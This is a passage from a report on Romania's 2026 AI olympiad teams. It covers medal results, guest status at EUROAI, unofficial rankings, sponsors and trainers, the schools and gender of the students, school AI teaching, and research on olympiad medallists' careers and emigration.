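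Tribuna Învățământului reported an attendance of "over 120", but the organiser counted 98 students, or 148 people including the 50 mentors and team members. The discrepancy remains unexplained.

### The teams from ROAI and ONIA

Agerpres carried the list of EUROAI medallists and Bursa published the one for IOAI.

| Student | School | EUROAI (ROAI team) | IOAI (ONIA team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil-Andrei Burloi | International Informatics, Bucharest | Gold | – |
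| Andrei Ciortea-Suciu | Silvania, Zalău | Silver | – |
| Tudor Morariu | International Informatics, Bucharest | Silver | – |
| Radu Ilie-Goga | Tudor Vianu, Bucharest | Silver | – |
| Mihnea-Petru Apostol | Matei Basarab, Râmnicu Vâlcea | Silver | – |
| Ștefan-Alexandru Asandei | National College, Iași | Silver | – |
| Darius-Adrian Dobre | Matei Basarab, Râmnicu Vâlcea | Silver | Silver |
| Iulian Nistor | Tiberiu Popoviciu, Cluj-Napoca | Silver | Bronze |
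| David Georgescu | C. D. Loga, Timișoara | – | Gold |
| Alexandru Thury-Burileanu | Mircea cel Bătrân, Constanța | – | Gold |
| Roland Petrean | Silvania, Zalău | – | Gold |
| Mihnea-Teodor Stoica | International Informatics, Bucharest | – | Silver |
| Daniel-Antoniu Bence-Muk | George Barițiu, Cluj-Napoca | – | Bronze |
| Matei-Tudor Pop | Avram Iancu, Cluj-Napoca | – | Bronze |

Dobre and Nistor both got through two national selections in one spring, then competed in Astana two weeks after EUROAI ended. The same students could therefore follow both paths, despite the split between the organisers.

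The other 12 names are harder to interpret. Burloi may have entered ONIA and missed the team, or never entered. The same is true of Petrean and ROAI. Without entry lists for both contests, it is impossible to tell whether the two selections ranked the same people differently or mostly tested different people.

Three members of the 2025 Beijing team competed again in 2026, Morariu and Asandei at EUROAI and Petrean at IOAI. Silvania in Zalău and the International Theoretical High School of Informatics in Bucharest each had different students on the EUROAI and IOAI teams.

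The ONIA team won three golds and the ROAI team one, but this is not evidence that ONIA chose better students, because the olympiads had different problems and opponents. Dobre and Nistor were the only Romanian students who competed in both. Each won silver at EUROAI, then one won silver and the other bronze at IOAI. Two students are far too few to establish how medals in the two contests compare.

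### EUROAI in July

EUROAI contestants had five hours on each of two days to solve that day's three problems, each worth up to 100 points, according to *Prvý ročník Európskej olympiády v AI (EUROAI)*, a short report on the Czech technology site Root.cz. The topics included computer vision, recognising text in images, mathematical and physical modelling, and the security of machine learning. *Romania wins one gold, seven silver medals at first Central European Olympiad* (Dumitrescu, 2026) also lists interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its results.

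The problems were hard. The winner, Roman Mielamud of Ukraine, scored 323 out of 600 points. Burloi had the third-highest score, and the other seven Romanians won silver. Ukraine came second in the team ranking, according to UOI, but the published reports do not give Romania's place.

Two other reports support UOI's count of 94 contestants. The press release on Romania's results gave more than 90, and Root.cz gave 90. The host, Babeș-Bolyai University, gave the opening-day figure of over 200 students from 32 countries in a release that Agerpres reported.

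Online contestants probably do not explain the whole gap, because Root.cz's 90 already includes some. More likely, the university counted everyone it expected in the delegations. Root.cz says a delegation had four contestants and two leaders, so 32 full delegations would have 192 members. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the number well.

### Why was Romania a guest at its own olympiad?

The press release says the education ministry decided Romania should take part as a guest delegation, and that the organisers later adjusted the official ranking under the contest's rules. It doesn't say what the adjustment was or make clear when the ministry decided. The ranking changed after Burloi had placed third, but the ministry could have decided earlier.

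The rules of EJOI, a European informatics olympiad for younger students, show what guest status can mean. Guests receive medals, with certificates stating that their result is equivalent to that level, but the organisers do not count them when distributing medals among the eligible countries.

If EUROAI has a similar rule, Burloi kept his gold medal but lost his official third place to the next eligible contestant. Later accounts fit this reading. Dumitrescu, citing the ministry, reported one gold and seven silvers, and in November Mărăcine still credited Burloi with Romania's only gold at the olympiad.

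Guest status also makes a difference to other countries. Half of EUROAI's official contestants win medals, in the ratio of one gold to two silvers to three bronzes. This is roughly what would happen with 94 contestants:

| | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medals if Romania is official | 8 | 16 | 23 | 47 |
| Left for other countries | 7 | 9 | 23 | 39 |
| Other countries' medals if Romania is a guest | 7 | 14 | 22 | 43 |

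The main effect would be five more silvers for the visitors. The real totals were probably a little lower, because some other contestants may also have been guests or unofficial online participants.

The ministry's reasons are unknown. When IOAI announced the contest in December 2025, guest participation was meant for countries outside Europe, so the plan for Romania must have changed in the next seven months.

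One possible reason for the guest status is the size of the team. Romania entered eight students instead of the usual four, and a host can enter its extra students as guests to avoid taking too many medals from its visitors. But that would explain guest status for only four of the eight.

The ministry may also have worried about fairness, since Nitro was involved in both the Romanian selection and the contest. However, hosts compete officially elsewhere. Kazakhstan, for example, won eight medals when it hosted IOAI in Astana.

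A problem with official recognition would better explain why the ministry, not the organisers, made the decision. Under the ministry's 2025 rules, the minister authorises Romanian teams for contests on an approved list, and students must qualify through a national stage. It is unclear whether ROAI or EUROAI had that approval. If either lacked it, guest status would have let the students compete without being an official national team. But the ministry co-organised EUROAI and sent representatives to the opening ceremony, so it can hardly have objected to the event as a whole.

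IOAI's plans for Europe may also have played a part in the ministry's decision, though the evidence is weaker and nothing connects the two. In May, IOAI (2026) announced that the first European Olympiad in AI would take place in Serbia in 2027, so it evidently did not count the Cluj contest as its European olympiad. Root.cz reports that EUROAI is also going to Serbia in 2027, so the two may be the same event.

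Recognition is the most plausible of these reasons, but only a statement from the ministry or its list of approved contests could confirm it.

### IOAI in August

All eight members of the ONIA team won medals in Astana. Bursa reports that the ministry, HRIA and the Union of Computer Science Teachers supported the team's participation. These three are also ONIA's main backers.

Romania had also won eight medals out of eight in Beijing a year earlier. Tudor-Ștefan Mușat won the gold. Petrean, Morariu, Ștefan-Alexandru Dumitrașcu and Mihai-Adrian Mocanu won silver, and Mircea Maxim Rebengiuc, Simon Slănină and Asandei won bronze. Petrean, the only student on both IOAI teams, improved from silver to gold in 2026.

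All eight Romanian contestants won medals for the second time in a row, a strong result because only about half of IOAI's contestants win one. Eight average contestants would all win medals about once in 256 attempts (½⁸) if their results were independent.

The rise from one gold to three is weaker evidence of progress, because the same level of ability could easily have produced both results. If each Romanian had a one-in-four chance of gold in both years, the average of the two results, a team of eight would win at least three golds 32% of the time and at most one gold 37% of the time.

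Gold may also have been easier to win in Astana. IOAI's 2025 rule gives gold to about a twelfth of the contestants, so a larger field means more golds. The University of Bucharest counted 284 contestants in Beijing, which means 24 golds. (IOAI's total of 310 probably includes GAITE, which has separate awards.) Astana had 473 students, according to TÜBİTAK. If they had all competed for medals under the same rule, there would have been 40 golds.

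The real number of golds was lower if the 473 include GAITE students. But many of the new teams had little experience, so the growth probably helped established countries such as Romania.

### Who ranked Romania fourth?

Several news reports put Romania fourth in the world at IOAI 2026. That ranking almost certainly comes from an unofficial medal table that orders countries by golds, then silvers, then bronzes. It is unclear who compiled the table.

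Neither Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania comes in fourth at International Olympiad in AI with 8 medals*, nor Stanciuc (2026), in *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad, winning eight medals*, gives a source for Romania's ranking. Dumitrescu does cite Robert Mihai Colca, one of the team's coordinators, for the medals and the number of countries.

Foreign reports make the method clearer. DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* (2026) explicitly refers to "unofficial" medal standings. Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) puts Poland third, behind Russia and China. The results of four countries can be used to check the order, including Vietnam's from DTiNews' *Vietnam wins seven medals at International AI Olympiad* (2026):

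| Country | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total | Reported place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 3rd |
| Romania | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4th |
| Kazakhstan | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6th |
| Vietnam | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | Not given |

Poland, Romania and Kazakhstan each won eight medals, so ranking them by total medals would have left them tied. Counting golds first gives the reported order, and so does giving three points for a gold, two for a silver and one for a bronze. Under that points system, Poland has 20, Romania 16 and Kazakhstan 14. Ranking by the students' combined scores could also have produced this order, but DKNews.kz's wording suggests that the ranking was based on medals.

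Ranked the same way, by golds first, Romania came seventh in Beijing. Its rise to fourth depends heavily on the two extra golds, so it is no stronger evidence of progress than those golds are.

Countries that send two full teams also have an advantage in a medal table. A country with only four students would have needed four golds to finish above Romania, because with three golds and a silver it would have ranked lower, as Romania had more silvers. Stanciuc writes that Romania outscored the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and several other rich countries. This is true in the medal table, but some of those countries may have had half as many contestants. In Beijing, for example, France and the United Kingdom had four each.

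Stanciuc also argues that the state had little to do with the result, citing Romania's low research spending and stalled AI policy. The criticism of national policy is fair, but the state was involved in the olympiad. The ministry awarded ONIA's medals and supported the team, and one of the two coordinators of the team's training works at a public university.

The three golds at IOAI were still unusual for Romania. Before the Astana contest, Babeș-Bolyai University had counted only two golds among the 27 medals Romanians had won at IOAI and IAIO since 2024.

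### The next IAIO team

The names of Romania's team for the next IAIO were not public by early December 2026. VOV reports that the olympiad will take place in Da Nang, Vietnam, from 25 February to 2 March 2027, with about 300 delegates from more than 40 countries. That would be about twice the attendance in Ljubljana.

The 2026 ROAI selection was due to supply this team as well as the EUROAI team. There would hardly be time to use the 2027 olympiad instead, because its first round will end only about ten days before the contest in Da Nang if ROAI keeps to its 2026 calendar. Some of the 2026 contestants may have finished school by then, but Burloi, who was in tenth grade in November, will still be a student. Da Nang should be the first IAIO at which Romania's results reflect the 2026 selection.

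## What do students and Romania gain from the olympiads?

Students gain training that their schools rarely offer, and some olympiad students have started to teach beginners. The gains for Romania are harder to establish. AI olympiads are too new for anyone to have followed contestants into their careers, and most mathematics medallists from earlier decades now work abroad.

### Who pays and who teaches?

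The three teams of 2026 had different backers, but people from universities led all of them.

| Team | Financial and other support | Trainers and leaders |
|---|---|---|
| IAIO, February | Nitro paid all fees and travel | Carla Crivoi and Miruna Zăvelcă (University of Bucharest) travelled with the team |
| EUROAI, July | Sponsors and partners, amounts unknown | Miron Radu (Alexandru Ioan Cuza University), Ciprian Păduraru (University of Bucharest) |
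| IOAI, August | Ministry, HRIA and the informatics teachers' union, amounts unknown | Robert Mihai Colca (West University of Timișoara), Mihai Nan (Politehnica) |

Nitro also organised the IAIO team's participation, according to Tribuna Învățământului.

The press release about the July team, carried by Agerpres, thanks ReaktorX, Bucharest Cram School, Algolymp, Jane Street and other partners. It thanks them in the passage on ROAI, but "the competition" they supported could also mean EUROAI. The release does not specify what they contributed. Jane Street has an obvious interest in such contests, since trading firms recruit people who are good at mathematics and programming.

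The IOAI delegation was probably the most expensive. IOAI's standard fees for two teams come to €5,600, and the eight students also had to travel to Kazakhstan.

The training depends on a few people, such as Nan and Crivoi, who both trained the 2025 IOAI team. Former contestants' introductory videos reach more students than a camp can, but the squads' training would soon suffer if two or three trainers left.

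### Did the state have little to do with the IOAI medals?

The state helped the team that won the medals, so Stanciuc's argument in The Next Web that it had little to do with them is wrong if taken literally. The ministry supported the team, both coordinators of its training came from public universities, and one of those universities, Politehnica, hosted ONIA's final. HRIA, another backer, is a project of seven universities and eight smaller companies.

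Bursa reported that the West University of Timișoara presented Colca's work with the team as an example of its own strategy. Colca did help prepare the team, though the university also has an interest in sharing credit for the three gold medals.

Stanciuc's evidence is about national policy, so it doesn't show who trained the eight teenagers. Romania spends well under 1% of GDP on research and development, against an EU average above 2%, and the government quietly shelved its "AI adviser", ION.

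Her claim is much more accurate for the years before a student reaches the national squad. The two gold medallists whose stories are known, one from each summer team, both started on their own. The state then helped select and train the IOAI team. It is unknown how many medals the same students would have won without that help.

### Which schools and counties do the teams come from?

Without lists of the 2026 finalists, the only students who can be counted by school are those on the international teams.

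| Team | Students | Schools | Counties | Students at schools with "informatics" in the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| EUROAI | 8 | 6 | 4 and Bucharest | 6 |
| IOAI | 8 | 8 | 5 and Bucharest | 3 |
| All three | 18 | 14 | 9 and Bucharest | 8 |

The last row counts Darius-Adrian Dobre and Iulian Nistor once each, although they were on two teams.

Success is fairly concentrated. Five informatics schools supplied 8 of the 18 students, and 32 of Romania's 41 counties had no students on a team. Bucharest had four students and Cluj three. But Vâlcea and Sălaj, whose main cities have no large university, had two each, as many as Constanța. One good school, or even one good teacher, may matter more than the size of the city.

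Most of the ROAI team came from informatics schools, while most of the ONIA team did not. Each team had eight students, so the difference could easily be chance.

Counting only students from informatics schools understates how many team members were already strong programmers, because a school's name is only a rough guide to what its students know. Alexandru Thury-Burileanu, who won gold at IOAI, attends Mircea cel Bătrân in Constanța, which is not an informatics school by name. Dobran (2026), in *Elev român, medalie de aur la Olimpiada de Inteligență Artificială*, reports that he had also won silver medals at the national informatics olympiad and a bronze in informatics at the international Zhautykov olympiad.

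Team lists are a poor measure of access, because a county with no team members may have had dozens of students in the first round, or none. A breakdown of ROAI's 534 registrations by county, school and sex would be a much better measure, but the organisers have not published one.

Girls are probably the least represented group on the teams. The lists don't include the contestants' sex, but all 18 students have first names that Romanians normally give to boys.

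A shortage of girls who are good at mathematics is an unlikely explanation. In the same month as the two national finals, Romania's team won three golds and a bronze at the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Bordeaux and came first among the European countries, according to Mediafax's *Romania Takes First Place at the 2026 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad* (2026). One of the team's two leaders, Anca Băltărigă, teaches at the International Computer Science High School in Bucharest, which three members of the 2026 AI teams attend.

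The gender gap is not specific to AI or Romania. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, note that women have historically made up less than 10% of contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They suggest girls' contests as one remedy, but also point out that some gifted students dislike competing, and such contests would not help them.

### What do ordinary high schools teach about AI?

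Burloi, who said that schools do not teach AI, is one student at one school, but Romanian high schools do not appear to offer AI as a regular subject in 2026. The AI teaching that exists depends on individual teachers and projects.

Dragoș Vlad, then head of the Authority for the Digitalisation of Romania, told Edupedu that the goals of a national strategic framework for AI included an optional school subject. It is unclear how many schools now offer one.

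Teachers had started earlier with a first machine learning course for Romanian schools, which has a community of more than 100 high school teachers and over 400 students, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. In 2021 its organisers began work on a curriculum that they wanted the ministry to recognise. Two teachers at a national college in Râmnicu Vâlcea adapted the course. Two members of the 2026 teams are from the same city, but they attend a different school and there is no evidence that they took the course.

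The largest effort, a more recent project, reached 17,626 pupils, almost three times its target of 6,000, according to a report from the Romanian Ministry of Education (2026). It involved 932 teachers in 295 schools and other educational institutions, and 100 "ambassadors" each coordinated at least seven teachers.

That is about 33 times the number of students who registered for ROAI, so pupils are far more likely to first encounter AI through the project than through an olympiad. But the project averaged only 60 pupils per institution, roughly two classes, so most pupils at the participating schools probably missed it. The totals also do not measure how much anyone learned, since a pupil who attended one lesson and a pupil who trained a model could each count as one beneficiary.

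For a student who wants to train models seriously, this leaves the internet and the olympiads.

### What do contestants say they gained?

Burloi was drawn to AI because there was so much about it he did not know. He had used ChatGPT before high school without understanding exactly how it worked, and he told HotNews that he was curious about "so many new concepts", as Vremea Nouă reported. The olympiad gave him more structured training with the squad. He thinks it is better to find ways to reduce AI's risks than to fear it.

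Thury-Burileanu started even younger. At 11 or 12 he was trying to write programs that would learn to play video games, and he returned to the subject in eleventh grade, when he knew enough to do it well. Astana was his first international contest on that scale, and the problems were harder than those he had practised in Romania. He told Dobran that the medal proved his work and nights of preparation had counted.

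Both students were interested in AI and had started working on it before they entered an olympiad. The olympiad gave them training, harder problems and public recognition. For other students, the first round may be the reason they train a model for the first time.

Journalists mostly interview gold medallists, but hundreds of students leave the contests in the early rounds. Some must have learned a lot, and others may have given up on the subject. If the olympiads are meant to spread AI skills, these students matter more than the medallists, but there appears to be no survey of them.

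To make it easier for others to get started in AI, a group of high school and university olympiad students set up RAISE (Romanian AI Student Empowerment), a one-day conference at Politehnica on 17 October 2026. Tătaru (2026), in *Un grup de olimpici români organizează o conferință despre AI*, describes it as the conference the organisers wished they had had as beginners, with people who work in AI explaining it from scratch. Tătaru calls the organisers olympiad students but does not specify which olympiads they had entered.

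The programme covered the basics of machine learning, how a model works internally, and how software engineers use language models. The RAISE Cup, a contest with practical problems to solve on the spot, followed on the same day. Students could also ask researchers and people from industry for advice about university and careers, which a student in a small town may have no other way of getting.

Tătaru wrote five days before the conference, so the attendance is unknown. A one-day event in Bucharest is hard for students in much of the country to attend. The group's online community, which runs all year on Discord and Instagram, may help them more than the conference does.

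### Do olympiads produce scientists?

The best evidence comes from mathematics, where former contestants are old enough to have careers. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. It matched their names with databases of doctorates and mathematics publications, and with lists of Fields Medal winners and speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

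About 22% of the contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics. Each additional point scored, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of earning a doctorate and with 2.6% more publications.

Contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Contestants from lower-middle-income countries, which included Romania at the time, were about 10 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from rich countries, 26% of whom earned one. Poorer universities at home could explain this, but so could better-paid careers outside mathematics.

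Informatics is closer to AI. Agarwal and colleagues looked up the top 100 contestants from each of five science olympiads in 2000 and found that 58% had earned a doctorate in some field. Among the informatics contestants, 46% had, compared with about 1% of the US population. Informatics medallists were also about ten times as likely as graduates of ten leading universities to win a major science prize, though only about 1 in 400 did.

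These figures show that olympiads are good at finding talented people, but not that they make people more successful. Suppose that 40% of very strong mathematics students earn a doctorate whether or not they enter a contest, and 1% of everyone else does. If an olympiad gives medals only to very strong students, its medallists will be 40 times as likely to earn a doctorate, even if the olympiad has no effect.

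One way around this is to compare students just above and just below a medal cut-off. If 21 points earn a silver medal and 20 a bronze, students with those two scores are almost equally good, and which medal they get is largely luck. If the better medal itself helped, the students with 21 points should do clearly better afterwards. Agarwal and Gaule made this comparison and found no sign that a better medal led more people to take a doctorate.

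This is evidence against an effect of the medal, but it reveals little about the effect of the olympiad as a whole. Students on both sides of the line had gone through the same national rounds, camps and international contest, and those months of training could matter much more than the colour of a medal. Agarwal and colleagues write that there is even less evidence on the value of that training.

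They also cite a study of Brazil's mathematics olympiad for public schools, in which Moreira used the same method and found that an honourable mention raised the confidence of the winners and their schoolmates. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for ROAI and ONIA, because it concerns a national contest and includes students who won nothing. However, greater confidence does not necessarily lead to a career, and the Brazilian contest, with about 18 million students, is far larger than ROAI or ONIA.

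Comparable career data for AI olympiads would not be nearly complete until about 2037. The first IOAI was in 2024, and in Agarwal and Gaule's data, 90% of those who earned a mathematics doctorate had done so within 13 years of their last olympiad.

Romanian organisers could learn something sooner by recording each year who finished just above and just below the cut-off for the national stage, then asking both groups a few years later what they were studying and where. With 30 students on each side, five years would give two groups of 150. If about half of each group went on to study computing, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.25 / 150 + 0.25 / 150) = 0.058, or about 6 percentage points. Only an effect of roughly 12 points or more would stand out clearly, so the comparison would miss a small benefit, but it would still be better evidence than any number of medals.

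### Do the medallists stay in Romania?

By 2023, more than three-quarters of the Romanians who won IMO medals between 1986 and 2005 were working abroad. More than 80% of these medallists earned a doctorate, and 98% of those doctorates came from foreign universities. This pattern does not hold across the region, since only 14% of the Polish medallists with doctorates had earned them abroad.

These students grew up in a poorer country, and many left before Romania joined the EU in 2007. Today's contestants may choose to stay, as Romania now has a large technology industry. But Stanciuc cites the European Commission's latest assessment, which found that Romania trains many graduates in information and communication technology and has persistent trouble keeping them. Her article gives no emigration rate, so we can't tell whether olympiad medallists leave more often than other technology graduates.

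Where medallists study seems to affect where they later work. Across all countries, more than 70% of IMO medallists who earned doctorates abroad stayed abroad, while fewer than 20% of those who earned them at home worked in another country. Better doctoral places in Romania would probably keep some medallists there, but the effect must be smaller than this gap suggests, because people who already want to emigrate are also more likely to choose a foreign university.

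Emigration is not a complete loss. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research that found IMO medallists were more productive after moving to the United States, so their move may benefit science even when it doesn't benefit Romania. Some emigrants also help Romania from abroad. Răzvan Pașcanu, an AI researcher who made his career at DeepMind in London, worked with four Romanian teachers on the machine learning curriculum for schools.
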